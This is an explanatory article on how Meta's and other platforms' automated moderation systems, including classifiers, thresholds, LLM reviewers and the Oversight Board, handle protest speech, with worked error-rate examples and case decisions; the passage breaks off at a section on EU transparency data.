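# Automated moderation of political speech during protests and unrest

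## How does an automated system decide what happens to a post?

Content moderation means deciding which posts a social media platform leaves up, restricts or removes under its own written rules. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions because users post billions of items a day, too many for any staff to review. Mistakes do more harm during protests and unrest. A platform may take down, hide or restrict speech it should have left alone, which is called over-removal. This can happen to a slogan or a video of police violence while the march is still going on. Platforms can also leave up posts they should have removed, such as a real call to violence on a day when someone might act on it, and this is called under-removal.

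Much of the public record concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because an outside body, the Oversight Board, publishes rulings on the company's decisions and explains its reasoning. When a post disappears from either platform, the cause may be software, a human reviewer, or a written rule that both applied correctly, and these look the same from the outside.

### The path of one video

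In a hypothetical case, a woman films forty seconds of a march. The video shows a crowd chanting against the president, a police officer hitting a man with a baton and, at the back, a banner with the emblem of an armed group. She uploads it to Instagram with the caption "This is happening now".

An early check compares her file with a matching bank, a store of banned images and videos. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the software acts on any new post that matches a known violating one or comes very close to it, which helps against a meme that spreads in thousands of copies. Meta illustrates the weakness of this method with three images: a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a version in which two changed words make the headline true. People see the difference easily, but software set loosely enough to catch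 the screenshot also removes the true version. If somebody posted the same footage as the woman at the march the day before, with a caption praising attacks on the police, and Meta put the clip in the bank, the software can remove her upload whatever she wrote under it.

If nothing matches, the video goes to classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule, so the same video may get one score for graphic violence and another for hate speech. According to Meta, a separate enforcement system then uses the score to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. The platform acts automatically when the score is above a set threshold. Meta (2020) announced that its systems would automatically remove more content of all types where a violation was extremely likely. If the threshold for graphic violence were 0.95, a video scoring 0.97 would be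 removed before any employee saw it, while one scoring 0.80 might wait for a reviewer, perhaps with a smaller audience in the meantime.

Meta groups its possible actions into remove, reduce and inform. Reducing a post, also called demotion, means showing it to fewer people without removing it, and the person who posted it may think that nobody was interested. Informing includes adding a warning screen that viewers have to click through. A removal can also bring a strike against the account. Repeated strikes can lead to limits on posting and eventually to suspension, so a mistake about one video can contribute to its owner being unable to post anything else.

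Some accounts get extra protection through Cross-check, a Meta programme that lets the company designate important civic accounts for human review before it makes a damaging decision against them. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) asked why Cross-check had not covered the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump, which Meta had removed before the midterm elections. They said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reported that Meta blamed technical glitches, which does not explain which part of the moderation process failed.

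A post that passes every automatic check can still re-enter the system when another user reports it. But Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports that, for most types of violation, of the content Meta acted on, software found more than 90% before any user reported it. These detections include posts that software sends to a review team for a decision, although Meta says most removals happen automatically.

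Meta ranks posts in its review queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so a protest video that spreads quickly will tend to be reviewed sooner. Meta also uses each reviewer's decision to train its technology, so a misreading that many reviewers share can end up in the next classifier.

If the video comes down, the woman can appeal to Meta. If Meta refuses, she can take the case to the Oversight Board.

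### Counting the mistakes

Suppose people publish 10,000 posts about the march, and 200 of them break the platform's rule against inciting violence. The counts in this example are invented. "Harmless" means only that a post does not break the written rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| Left up | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

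Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rule, here 160 of 258 (62%). Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed, here 160 of 200 (80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system removed, here 98 of 9,800 (1%).

The 98 mistakes look serious in the first figure, as 38% of everything the system took down, but trivial in the last. A company can truthfully report that it wrongly removes a tiny fraction of all posts even when a large fraction of its removals are wrong. Meta has published both kinds of figure, precision in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and the share of all content "removed incorrectly" in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

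Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. With a higher threshold, the system might remove only 10 harmless posts, but also only 100 of the 200 violations. Precision rises to 91% and recall drops to 50%, so half the real incitement stays online. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a classifier that better separates violations from harmless posts.

Precision also depends on what people are posting. If the march grows and the number of harmless posts doubles to 19,600, while the number of violations and the false positive rate stay the same, the system wrongly removes 196 posts instead of 98. Its precision falls from 62% to 45%, even though the software hasn't changed. An average across a whole platform over a quarter is therefore a poor guide to precision in one city during a week of unrest.

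### Rule errors and rights errors

All these measures use the platform's written rules as the standard for a correct decision. A decision that is wrong under those rules is a rule error. If the rules allow footage of police violence behind a warning screen but the software deletes the woman's video, anyone who reads the rules can see the mistake, and Meta may well agree on appeal.

Now suppose the platform removes the video because of the banner. Meta, like other platforms, keeps a banned-organisations list of groups and people whom users may not praise or support. Imagine a strict version of the rule that forbids showing a listed group's emblem unless the user condemns the group. The software flags the emblem, a reviewer confirms that the caption contains no condemnation, and the removal follows the rule at every step. It may still restrict speech that human rights law protects, since the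 woman was documenting a public event and not supporting anyone. A decision that follows the platform's rules but restricts protected speech is a rights error. Better enforcement would not prevent this error, because a reviewer or model that applied the strict rule perfectly would make it every time.

Most of the available evidence measures rule errors. Before Meta lets a new AI system make real enforcement decisions, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Those reviewers apply Meta's rules, so a system that accurately applies a bad rule passes the test, and a removal under that rule counts as a success in the precision figure. Finding rights errors requires someone willing to question the rule. Oversight Board members test decisions against Meta's policies, values and human rights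 commitments, and sometimes challenge the policies themselves, according to the Board's *How we do our work*.

### Who does the reviewing now

Until recently, the reviewer was a person, often a contractor. Meta's *Detecting violations* gives an undated figure of over 15,000 reviewers worldwide, some of them supplied by outside firms such as Accenture. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were introduced in a limited role. In January 2025, Meta said it had begun using them for a second opinion on some content before taking action, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

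On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that "over the next few years" more advanced AI systems would take on enforcement work and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these tools run on large language models. The model becomes an LLM reviewer, which reads a post together with the rules and gives the verdict a human reviewer used to give. Meta said it would switch only where the new systems consistently beat its existing methods in tests. People would still write the policies and make the highest-risk decisions. Meta's examples of those decisions were appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to law enforcement; they did not include ordinary appeals over a single deleted video.

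The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of all human review requests at Meta. According to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), AI was to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of the article differ on the timing and on the scope of the target. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, while *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, dates it to 2026 and adds that user appeals have usually gone to human reviewers. Social Media Today (2026) gives the target as 90% of all moderation tasks, which goes beyond what the other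 accounts support.

The "half" is half of the requests that would otherwise have reached a person. Matching banks and classifiers already settled many cases before that point, so the change removes people from the part of the process where they still made decisions. The models retain some of their judgement because they were trained partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise online. It also reports that Meta has told staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The Financial Times' sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says its tests show the models making fewer mistakes than people.

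*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of them cut by half or two-thirds. Staff also told the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). One monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase could reflect more takedowns, more people knowing where to report them, or both.

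TikTok and YouTube also rely heavily on automation. In its enforcement reports through 2025, TikTok attributed most of its video removals to automated systems, while YouTube reported that automated flagging first detected most of the videos it removed. These measures differ because a person may still decide what happens to a video that software has flagged.

### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's content decisions from outside the company. It had 20 members in July 2026, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Meta funds the board through a trust, appoints the trustees, and cannot take back money it has granted. Under the board's bylaws (2025), the trustees have no say in cases, and nobody may remove a member over a content decision.

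The woman with the video has 15 days from Meta's final answer to submit her case to the Oversight Board. She needs an active Facebook or Instagram account to do so, which is a problem for anyone whose account Meta has disabled. In May 2021, the Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook and Instagram but criticised the "indefinite" penalty. Its first review of Meta's general approach to disabling accounts was announced in the second half of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

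The Board issues three kinds of case decision. For a standard decision, a five-member panel examines the case in depth, and the whole Board reviews the draft. At least one panel member is from the region the post mainly affects. An expedited decision takes at most 30 days and is for urgent situations with real-world consequences. A summary decision is a short ruling on a case where Meta has already admitted its error, and it sets no precedent.

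Timing matters a good deal to someone posting about a protest. The Oversight Board may take up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide a standard one within 90 days of announcing it, after which Meta has seven days to comply. A user who files on the last permitted day could wait more than six months for her video to return. She cannot request an expedited review herself, because it requires either a referral from Meta or Meta's consent. The video may return sooner if Meta reverses its own decision, as it sometimes does once the Board brings a case to its attention.

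All three kinds of decision bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations or its policy advisory opinions, which give broader advice that Meta has asked for on a policy question. It must reply publicly to both. The 2025 bylaws allow 60 days, though Meta's *Further asked questions* gives 30 days for recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and said it had committed to implementing 80% of them or to exploring whether it could, a figure that counts finished reforms and feasibility studies together.

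A binding decision from the Board covers the post in question. Meta must also look for identical posts in a parallel context, but Meta itself decides whether it has the technical and operational capacity to act on them. So the Board can order Meta to restore the woman's video, but can only recommend that Meta change the threshold, the matching bank or the rule that took it down.

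## Why is protest speech hard for these systems?

People at a protest curse their leaders, name armed groups, film injuries and all post at once, and each of these looks like something a platform has good reason to remove. The resemblance can mislead a classifier or a human reviewer, and sometimes the written rule is at fault. Meta keeps removing the same kinds of post even after the Oversight Board has ordered it to restore one.

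### Threats that nobody means literally

Angry people often use violent language without planning violence. The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* explains that the Iranian slogan "marg bar Khamenei" translates literally as "death to Khamenei" but can also mean "down with Khamenei". A classifier that looks for incitement scores such a slogan wrongly because it is worded like a threat. Distinguishing rhetoric from a real threat usually requires information from outside the post about how people use the phrase locally and whether anyone is likely to act on it.

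The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026), a summary decision of 29 January, concerns four posts from July and August 2025. Meta had removed all four under its rule against violence and incitement.

In an Amharic comment under a post about Ethiopia's relations with China, a user backed Ethiopia's claim to the Eritrean port of Assab and hoped for peace between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The user also wrote that "this Nazi Isaias", meaning Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki, "should be eliminated". Meta later decided that "eliminated" meant removed from office, since people in the region often discuss that possibility. This is a generous reading, and a reviewer who saw only that sentence could reasonably have read it as a call to kill him.

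A post in Urdu accused officials in the Pakistani province of Balochistan of taking bribes for government jobs. Meta first translated one line as "May Allah drown those bastards" and later corrected this to "May Allah damn these corrupt and conscienceless officers". The company conceded that the line was a prayer expressing disdain. Anyone who judged the post from the first translation read a harsher sentence than the user wrote, although even that version asked God, not people, to harm the officials.

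The third user, writing in Ukrainian, blamed the country's politicians for "catastrophic" mistakes in response to the Russian offensive and told them they would be "judged and beaten harshly". Meta later decided this was criticism. The fourth post was an Italian comment on photos of an art event where performers played football with a replica of the Spanish dictator Franco's head. The user suggested doing the same with Mussolini's head and sending his admirers to Piazzale Loreto, the square in Milan where his corpse was displayed to a crowd in April 1945. Meta still regarded the place name as a sign of a threat, but found no imminent risk to Mussolini's sympathisers and concluded that the comment was not a veiled threat.

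Meta restored all four posts and accepted that its own rule had allowed them, so the removals were errors in applying that rule. Meta's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) mentions only an "initial review". Neither Meta nor the Board disclosed whether software or a person made the original decisions. The Board selected these four appeals, so they can't show how common the mistake is.

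The same ambiguity can hide a real threat. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight Board overturns Meta's decision* summarises a case from Peru in which Meta had left up a veiled threat against a human rights defender. The Board asked Meta to measure every year both the threats against such people that it leaves up and the political speech that it wrongly removes. Meta replied that measuring accuracy here was difficult because the right answer may depend on regional or historical context. The objection is fair, but the people who label examples for a classifier face the same difficulty, and their disagreements affect its scores.

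### Names on the banned list

A system that enforces a list of banned organisations searches for their names, which also appear in news reports, addresses and party statements. It can make a mistake when it matches a name, or later, when it decides how the user meant it.

In June 2025 the Oromo Liberation Front, a legal political party in Ethiopia, announced that it had regained its head office in Addis Ababa. Two Facebook users shared the press release, and Meta removed both posts. According to the Oversight Board's *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026), Meta later conceded that its list contained a different group with a similar name. The party once fought the government, which took it off the national terrorist list in 2018. A faction that refused to disarm kept fighting, and Ethiopia designated it a terrorist group in 2021. A model or a reviewer working from older material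 could easily mistake the party for the armed group.

Automated filters can also misclassify place names. Vera Eidelman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, described how Instagram blocked many posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, after its filter misclassified the hashtag as a reference to a terrorist organisation.

Even when the system matches the right name, it can mistake reporting for support. The Oversight Board's *Washington Post article on Israel Palestine* (2024) concerns a post linking to a news article that mentioned Hamas. Meta removed the post, then accepted that its policy permits news reporting about the group. The Oversight Board (2022) had already told Meta to better protect reporting on terrorist regimes, after the company removed an Indian newspaper's post about the Taliban.

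Even with perfect matching, the rule itself would be a problem because it restricts users from passing on a listed group's own messages. Suppose a listed armed group takes over a town and announces a curfew, and a resident forwards the announcement to the neighbours so that nobody gets shot. A system that removed the message would be following the rule but might put people in danger. The Oversight Board (2025) raised this kind of worry in a decision about posts from Syria, noting that civilians in a fast-moving conflict use social media to share information that can keep them safe.

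### Injuries filmed as evidence

A video of a wounded protester may look the same whether the person posting it wants to expose the violence or enjoys it. A graphic-violence classifier that scores only the images cannot distinguish between these motives. The caption might help, but people do not always use it to explain why they posted the video.

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes a video that Meta removed after a Ukrainian-language news organisation posted it. The video was about a soldier who, the organisation reported, crawled for five days from Russian captivity with his throat cut. The organisation called the footage evidence of torture. Meta's rule forbids videos of throat-slitting but allows still images of a slit throat behind a warning screen, and Meta eventually decided that the video should have had the screen. According to the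 Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026), Meta also conceded that videos from a hospital and a morgue during the Iranian protests should have had a warning screen.

Meta says these were errors under its own rule, but the rule makes them likely. Meta acknowledges in the rule's introduction that people share such footage to expose abuses, but the detailed prohibitions contain no general exception for this. The Board asked Meta to add one after a case from Sudan. Meta chose instead to keep removing this material by default and to allow it with a warning when there is additional context. A specialist team assesses that context when a case is escalated beyond ordinary review, and most people filming a protest have no way of getting their video to that team.

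### Dialect, disguised spelling and new slogans

Classifiers do best with the kind of text that is most common in their training data. Protesters often write as they speak, in dialect, or spell out Arabic or Amharic in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling. A word whose standard form appears thousands of times in the training data may be spelled in a way that rarely or never appears there. The score can then depend on whatever the classifier does recognise, which may be the one violent word in the sentence.

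Some developers hope that multilingual models will apply what they learn from languages with plenty of training text to languages with little. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* questions how well a model trained mainly on machine-translated English can handle humour or cultural nuance in Amharic. Such a model could get a strong average score while doing poorly in Amharic if most of the test is in English.

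People also disguise words on purpose. Palestinian activists who feared that Instagram was limiting their posts wrote "P*les+in1ans", according to Quartz's *Meta's Oversight Board says AI alone isn't enough*, and others used a watermelon emoji. People who want to spread hatred do the same. The Oversight Board describes a Polish post showing a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems missed the encouragement to suicide, and the post stayed up. If Meta trains a classifier to treat disguised spelling as suspicious, it may catch more posts like the Polish one, but it will also catch posts by activists who only wanted to avoid a wrongful restriction.

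New slogans cause a similar problem, even when no one is trying to hide their meaning. Engineers train a classifier on existing posts, so the training data doesn't include phrases that protesters invent later. Reviewers may not recognise a new phrase either. In Brazil, for example, protesters demanded "the source code" because they questioned the reliability of the country's electronic voting machines. A reviewer who mistook this for a programmer's complaint could misunderstand the rest of a post.

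### Bursts and organised reporting

Spam detection depends heavily on how accounts behave. Thousands of accounts that suddenly post the same hashtag may belong to a spam network or to protesters, and the system can block them before any classifier has analyzed the meaning of their posts.

On 1 June 2020 Instagram admitted that its anti-spam technology had blocked some posts about Black Lives Matter. The technology detected rapidly increasing activity, and the surge in posts with the movement's hashtag set it off, according to Engadget's *Instagram blames anti-spam tech for stopping some Black Lives Matter posts* (2020). A Fox Business article with the same title noted that some users complained that Instagram had also blocked posts about the protests without the hashtag. More than six years later, Meta again cited high-frequency activity when it explained the No Kings suspension, according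 to Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026).

When a system wrongly labels a comment as spam, the user may also have no way to get the mistake corrected. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) tested Instagram's automated responses with 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. It found that Instagram removed comments as "spam", including some about Israel and Palestine, without giving users an option to appeal.

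Opponents of a protest can try to produce the suspicious behaviour themselves. In November 2025, the Instagram accounts of Serbia's student movement suddenly gained large numbers of fake followers. A student told the Serbian broadcaster N1 that the attackers had also filed mass reports of inappropriate content, and that both tactics were meant to get the accounts shut down, according to Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* (2025). Between 16 and 18 January 2026, Meta suspended more than 20 accounts belonging to Serbian media outlets, journalists and activists, according to *Instagram sabotage* by the digital rights group SHARE Foundation. A few days later, the accounts of N1 and the magazine Radar each gained about 23,000 followers in an hour.

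The evidence is mixed on whether the fake followers caused the suspensions. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the civic organisation CRTA without a surge of fake followers, while the news outlet Zoomer had a surge and kept its account. The foundation collected testimony from twenty affected users but could not establish the mechanism. Most of these users eventually reached a human reviewer and promptly got their accounts back, which suggests but doesn't prove that software had made the original decision.

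*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described an organised mass-reporting network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. Meta bans this practice and removed the network. In March 2026 the media organisation Inform Africa alleged that similar campaigns were triggering automated removals of Ethiopian creators' posts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* (2026).

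A false report can lead to the removal of legitimate speech even when no classifier makes a mistake. In January 2025 two users reported a Facebook page that covered news in Somaliland and had about 90,000 followers. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025), one human reviewer removed the page for hateful conduct, along with four posts that nobody had reported and that did not break the rule. Six reviewers, including the original one, handled the appeals over the posts, and the removals stood. Meta later blamed the failed appeals on tiredness and on a software fault that automatically processed cases when reviewers stepped away from an open task. The appeal over the page itself never reached a reviewer.

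### Thresholds lowered in an emergency

When violence breaks out, a platform may let its software act on weaker evidence. Meta did this after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. If protest language has also raised the scores the software gives harmless posts, it will remove more of them without waiting for a reviewer.

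A small rise in the rate of false alarms greatly lowers precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, because harmless posts vastly outnumber violations. In a hypothetical example, users publish a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rule, and the system catches 900 of those. If it also wrongly flags one harmless post in 10,000, its precision is about 90%. If that rate rises to one in 1,000 during a protest, precision falls to about 47%.

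| | Posts that break the rule | Caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Protest language confuses the classifier | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| The same, and violations double | 2,000 | 1,800 | 998 | 64% |

In the second row, most of what the system flags is harmless. The extra incitement that comes with unrest would make a larger share of the flags correct, but even doubling the violations only partly makes up for the lost precision. Violations would have to rise almost tenfold, to about 9,900 per million, to bring precision back to 90% at the new error rate.

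### The case for acting fast

The same table gives a reason to lower the threshold. The system catches 90% of violations in all three rows, but when violations double, it misses 200 instead of 100. If some of those posts tell a crowd where to go and whom to attack, people can be killed while the posts wait for a reviewer.

On 3 January 2023 a Facebook user in Brazil called on people to "storm" Brasília and "besiege the three powers", meaning the presidency, Congress and the Supreme Court. The post included the slogan about the source code and an image of a fire in the square where all three stand. Four users reported it seven times in two days, according to the Oversight Board's decision. Meta left it up, and on 8 January rioters broke into all three buildings. The post may not have prompted anyone to go, but Meta's rules prohibited calls for forcible entry into high-risk locations, and the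 company had the reports in time to act. The Oversight Board also overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts from the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. It asked Meta to specify that its ban on severe threats of violence covers threats against places as well as people.

Supporters of fast removal can add that removing a post, unlike a killing, can be reversed. This is their strongest argument, and it holds for most posts, but it is weaker for evidence and warnings. In its decision on the Iranian videos, the Oversight Board pointed out that much of the value of such footage lies in the hours and days after the event. One of the users had posted the morgue video to help families find their dead, and restoring it months later could do little for them.

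Members of the Oversight Board have disagreed about how much context a platform may ignore in order to act quickly. In *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024), the Board upheld the removal of a video during violence between religious communities. Some members thought it was disproportionate to remove copies even when people shared them to condemn the violence or raise awareness of it.

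The Oversight Board's co-chairs warned in October 2026 that during political tension, Meta often removes too much political speech while leaving up harmful content. Changing the threshold for removing posts reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so an increase in both suggests that the system has become worse at telling slogans from threats. Lowering the threshold then catches more incitement only by removing many more slogans.

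### What better models could fix

Better models could prevent many errors that come from misunderstanding a post. A good translation would have helped with the Urdu prayer, and a model with information about Ethiopian politics could have distinguished the Oromo party from the armed group. The Oversight Board thinks that more advanced AI may be better at recognising when someone shares graphic footage to raise awareness, but it wants data to show this. Tech Policy Press cautions that generative models can reproduce and amplify social biases. New slogans will remain difficult unless someone gives the model current information about the protest.

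A model's ability to understand language is less useful against bursts of posts and false reports. A model could check whether an account that posts unusually fast is publishing ordinary news from a march, but only if the platform runs that check before the spam system blocks the account. Platforms could also stop treating many complaints as evidence against a post. Both are design decisions, as is the choice of threshold in an emergency.

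Other errors come from the rules and would occur even if reviewers understood every post perfectly. Meta wrongly removed a Threads post that used a "death to" phrase against Japan's prime minister, even though the reviewers spoke Japanese and understood the local context. According to Engadget's *In its first Threads case, Meta's Oversight Board asked for clarity*, the Board found that Meta did not empower reviewers to weigh context when someone used that phrase about a "high-risk" person. The Board has asked Meta to state in the rule that rhetorical threats of this kind are generally allowed, and to explain when the exception for high-risk people applies. By early 2026 Meta had reported progress but had not finished the change.

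The default removal of graphic evidence, the restrictions on relaying a listed group's messages, and Meta's emergency instructions to its reviewers also need a change of policy. In a case about a video of a man confronting an Iranian woman for not wearing the hijab, the Oversight Board recommended an addition to the Crisis Policy Protocol, Meta's plan for emergencies. The addition would make clear that figurative statements do not break the rule on threats if they are not intended to incite violence and are unlikely to do so. LLM reviewers would need this instruction as much as human reviewers do.

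## How often are the systems wrong, on the platforms' own figures?

Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that in December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, admitted that the company's error rates were too high and that it too often took down harmless posts. A year later Meta published its first worldwide estimate of those errors. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for that quarter.

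Meta reported that its mistake rate held steady in the fourth quarter, except during a "very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. The announcement did not include the dates of the bug or the kind of post affected. At the end of the first half of 2026, Meta reported average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Meta produces these figures by sampling posts it has acted on and having people label each one as violating its policies or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The sample mixes decisions by software and by human reviewers, so the result does not show which makes more mistakes. It also leaves out some enforcement actions, since Meta claims to cover only "the majority" of them.

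Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* charts the estimated number of wrongful removals. For the third quarter of 2025, Nightingale puts the counts at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 53 million in three months, or some 570,000 a day. If the bug struck on otherwise average days, it added more than half a million wrongful removals a day.

### One in a thousand and one in ten

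Meta reported that in the third quarter it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all items produced on the two platforms, and that about one in ten of its removals were mistakes. The two figures are consistent because Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced.

The smaller figure is an average that includes posts such as birthday greetings and holiday photos, which a classifier has little reason to act on. For a person whose post has already been removed, the relevant figure is one in ten. Even that may be far too low for protest videos, because most of what Meta removes looks nothing like them.

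Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items for spam each quarter and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose it removes 300 million spam posts with a precision of 92%, and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with a precision of 50%. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall precision of 91%, the figure Meta reports for Facebook. If the company then raised its precision on violence and incitement from 50% to 90%, the overall figure would rise by only one percentage point. Meta accounts for this by measuring each type of violation separately when it estimates the number of mistakes, but the precision it publishes is still one average per platform.

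### Fewer removals or better judgement?

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It ended its third-party fact-checking programme and dropped some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender identity. To enforce the remaining rules, Meta would keep using software to search for illegal content and severe violations, but would rely more on users to report less severe violations first.

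In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large-scale spam attacks, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It then switched off automated systems that made too many errors, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds and required more than one layer of review for some removals. Meta said that by the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. By August the reduction was more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

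A platform can halve its wrongful removals without getting better at recognising violations. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly. If it switches off half its enforcement at random, it removes 500 posts, 75 of them wrongly. Its precision is still 85%, and 425 violations it used to catch now stay up. With better judgement, it could have cut wrongful removals to 75 and still removed all 850 violations.

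Meta seems to have done both. Giving classifiers more information should have improved their judgement, while switching systems off and raising thresholds means removing less. Meta did report that it acted on less content across a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of it before users complained. The digital rights group SMEX objects that the new policy narrowed what Meta looks for, and that user reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because they depend on individual judgement. Meta announced the 75% fall without giving the number of US removals in the same weeks, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fall came from removing less.

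The precision figures are a better guide, though a rough one. Instagram's rise from about 87% to 92% means that the share of removals that were wrong fell from roughly 13% to 8%, which is a real improvement if the mix of removed posts stayed similar. Facebook's share barely changed over the same period. Neither platform's share is directly comparable to the "one or two in ten" figure from December 2024, which excluded the large spam attacks.

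### What stayed online

Meta publishes a precision figure but no recall figure. The closest measure is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Meta has described prevalence as largely consistent since the January change, with a few exceptions in each report. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is a recurring exception.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
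|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In the second quarter of 2025, Meta reported another increase and attributed it to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. Over eighteen months the figure roughly tripled, to about one view in 500. Meta acknowledges that the January change accounts for some of this rise, but changes in measurement make it impossible to tell how much. In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which adds a further complication.

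Meta did not list violence and incitement, the rule that covers threats, among the exceptions, which counts in its favour. But prevalence is a poor measure of the danger during unrest. If 2,000 people in one town see a call to burn down a police station, those views barely change a worldwide average. Prevalence also depends on Meta's current rules, so when Meta allows a kind of post, posts of that kind stop counting as violations however many people see them.

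The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside campaign group, examined almost 8 million Facebook comments aimed at members of the US Congress and found that abuse had tripled since Meta's January policy change, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Meta's policy from that of an angrier year in politics.

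### TikTok counts what it puts back

In the third quarter of 2025, TikTok removed about 204.5 million videos, or 0.7% of uploads, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Automated systems detected and removed 186.6 million of those videos. TikTok later reinstated 8.95 million videos, equal to 4.4% of the removals.

TikTok treats the share of removed videos that it later restores as evidence of accuracy. When the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked about mass reporting, TikTok (2026) replied that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had fallen to about 3.3%, or 6.3 million of 188.3 million videos, based on figures in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

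TikTok's and Meta's error rates count different things, so they don't show that TikTok makes half as many mistakes. TikTok's rate counts restored videos, which are mistakes that somebody noticed and TikTok agreed to correct. Meta's sampling also picks up wrongful removals that nobody appealed. Meta's closest equivalent to TikTok's rate is the share of its automated actions in the European Union that it later reversed, which was 4.1% on Facebook and Instagram combined for the first half of 2025. Its worldwide sampling a few months later found errors in about a tenth of removals. The two Meta measures cover different places and actions, but the gap suggests that counting restored posts misses many errors.

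TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy in the EU for the first half of 2025, when the company removed 27.8 million items. For the second half, TikTok reported about 112 million removals and said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today. Removals are unlikely to have quadrupled in six months, so the two reports probably count different things. By the later figures, automated systems made about 2.5 million wrong decisions in half a year.

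### Errors by rule and by language in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. These reports contain details that Meta's worldwide announcements lack. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025 and breaks down removals and appeals by rule. The percentages here are calculated from its counts.

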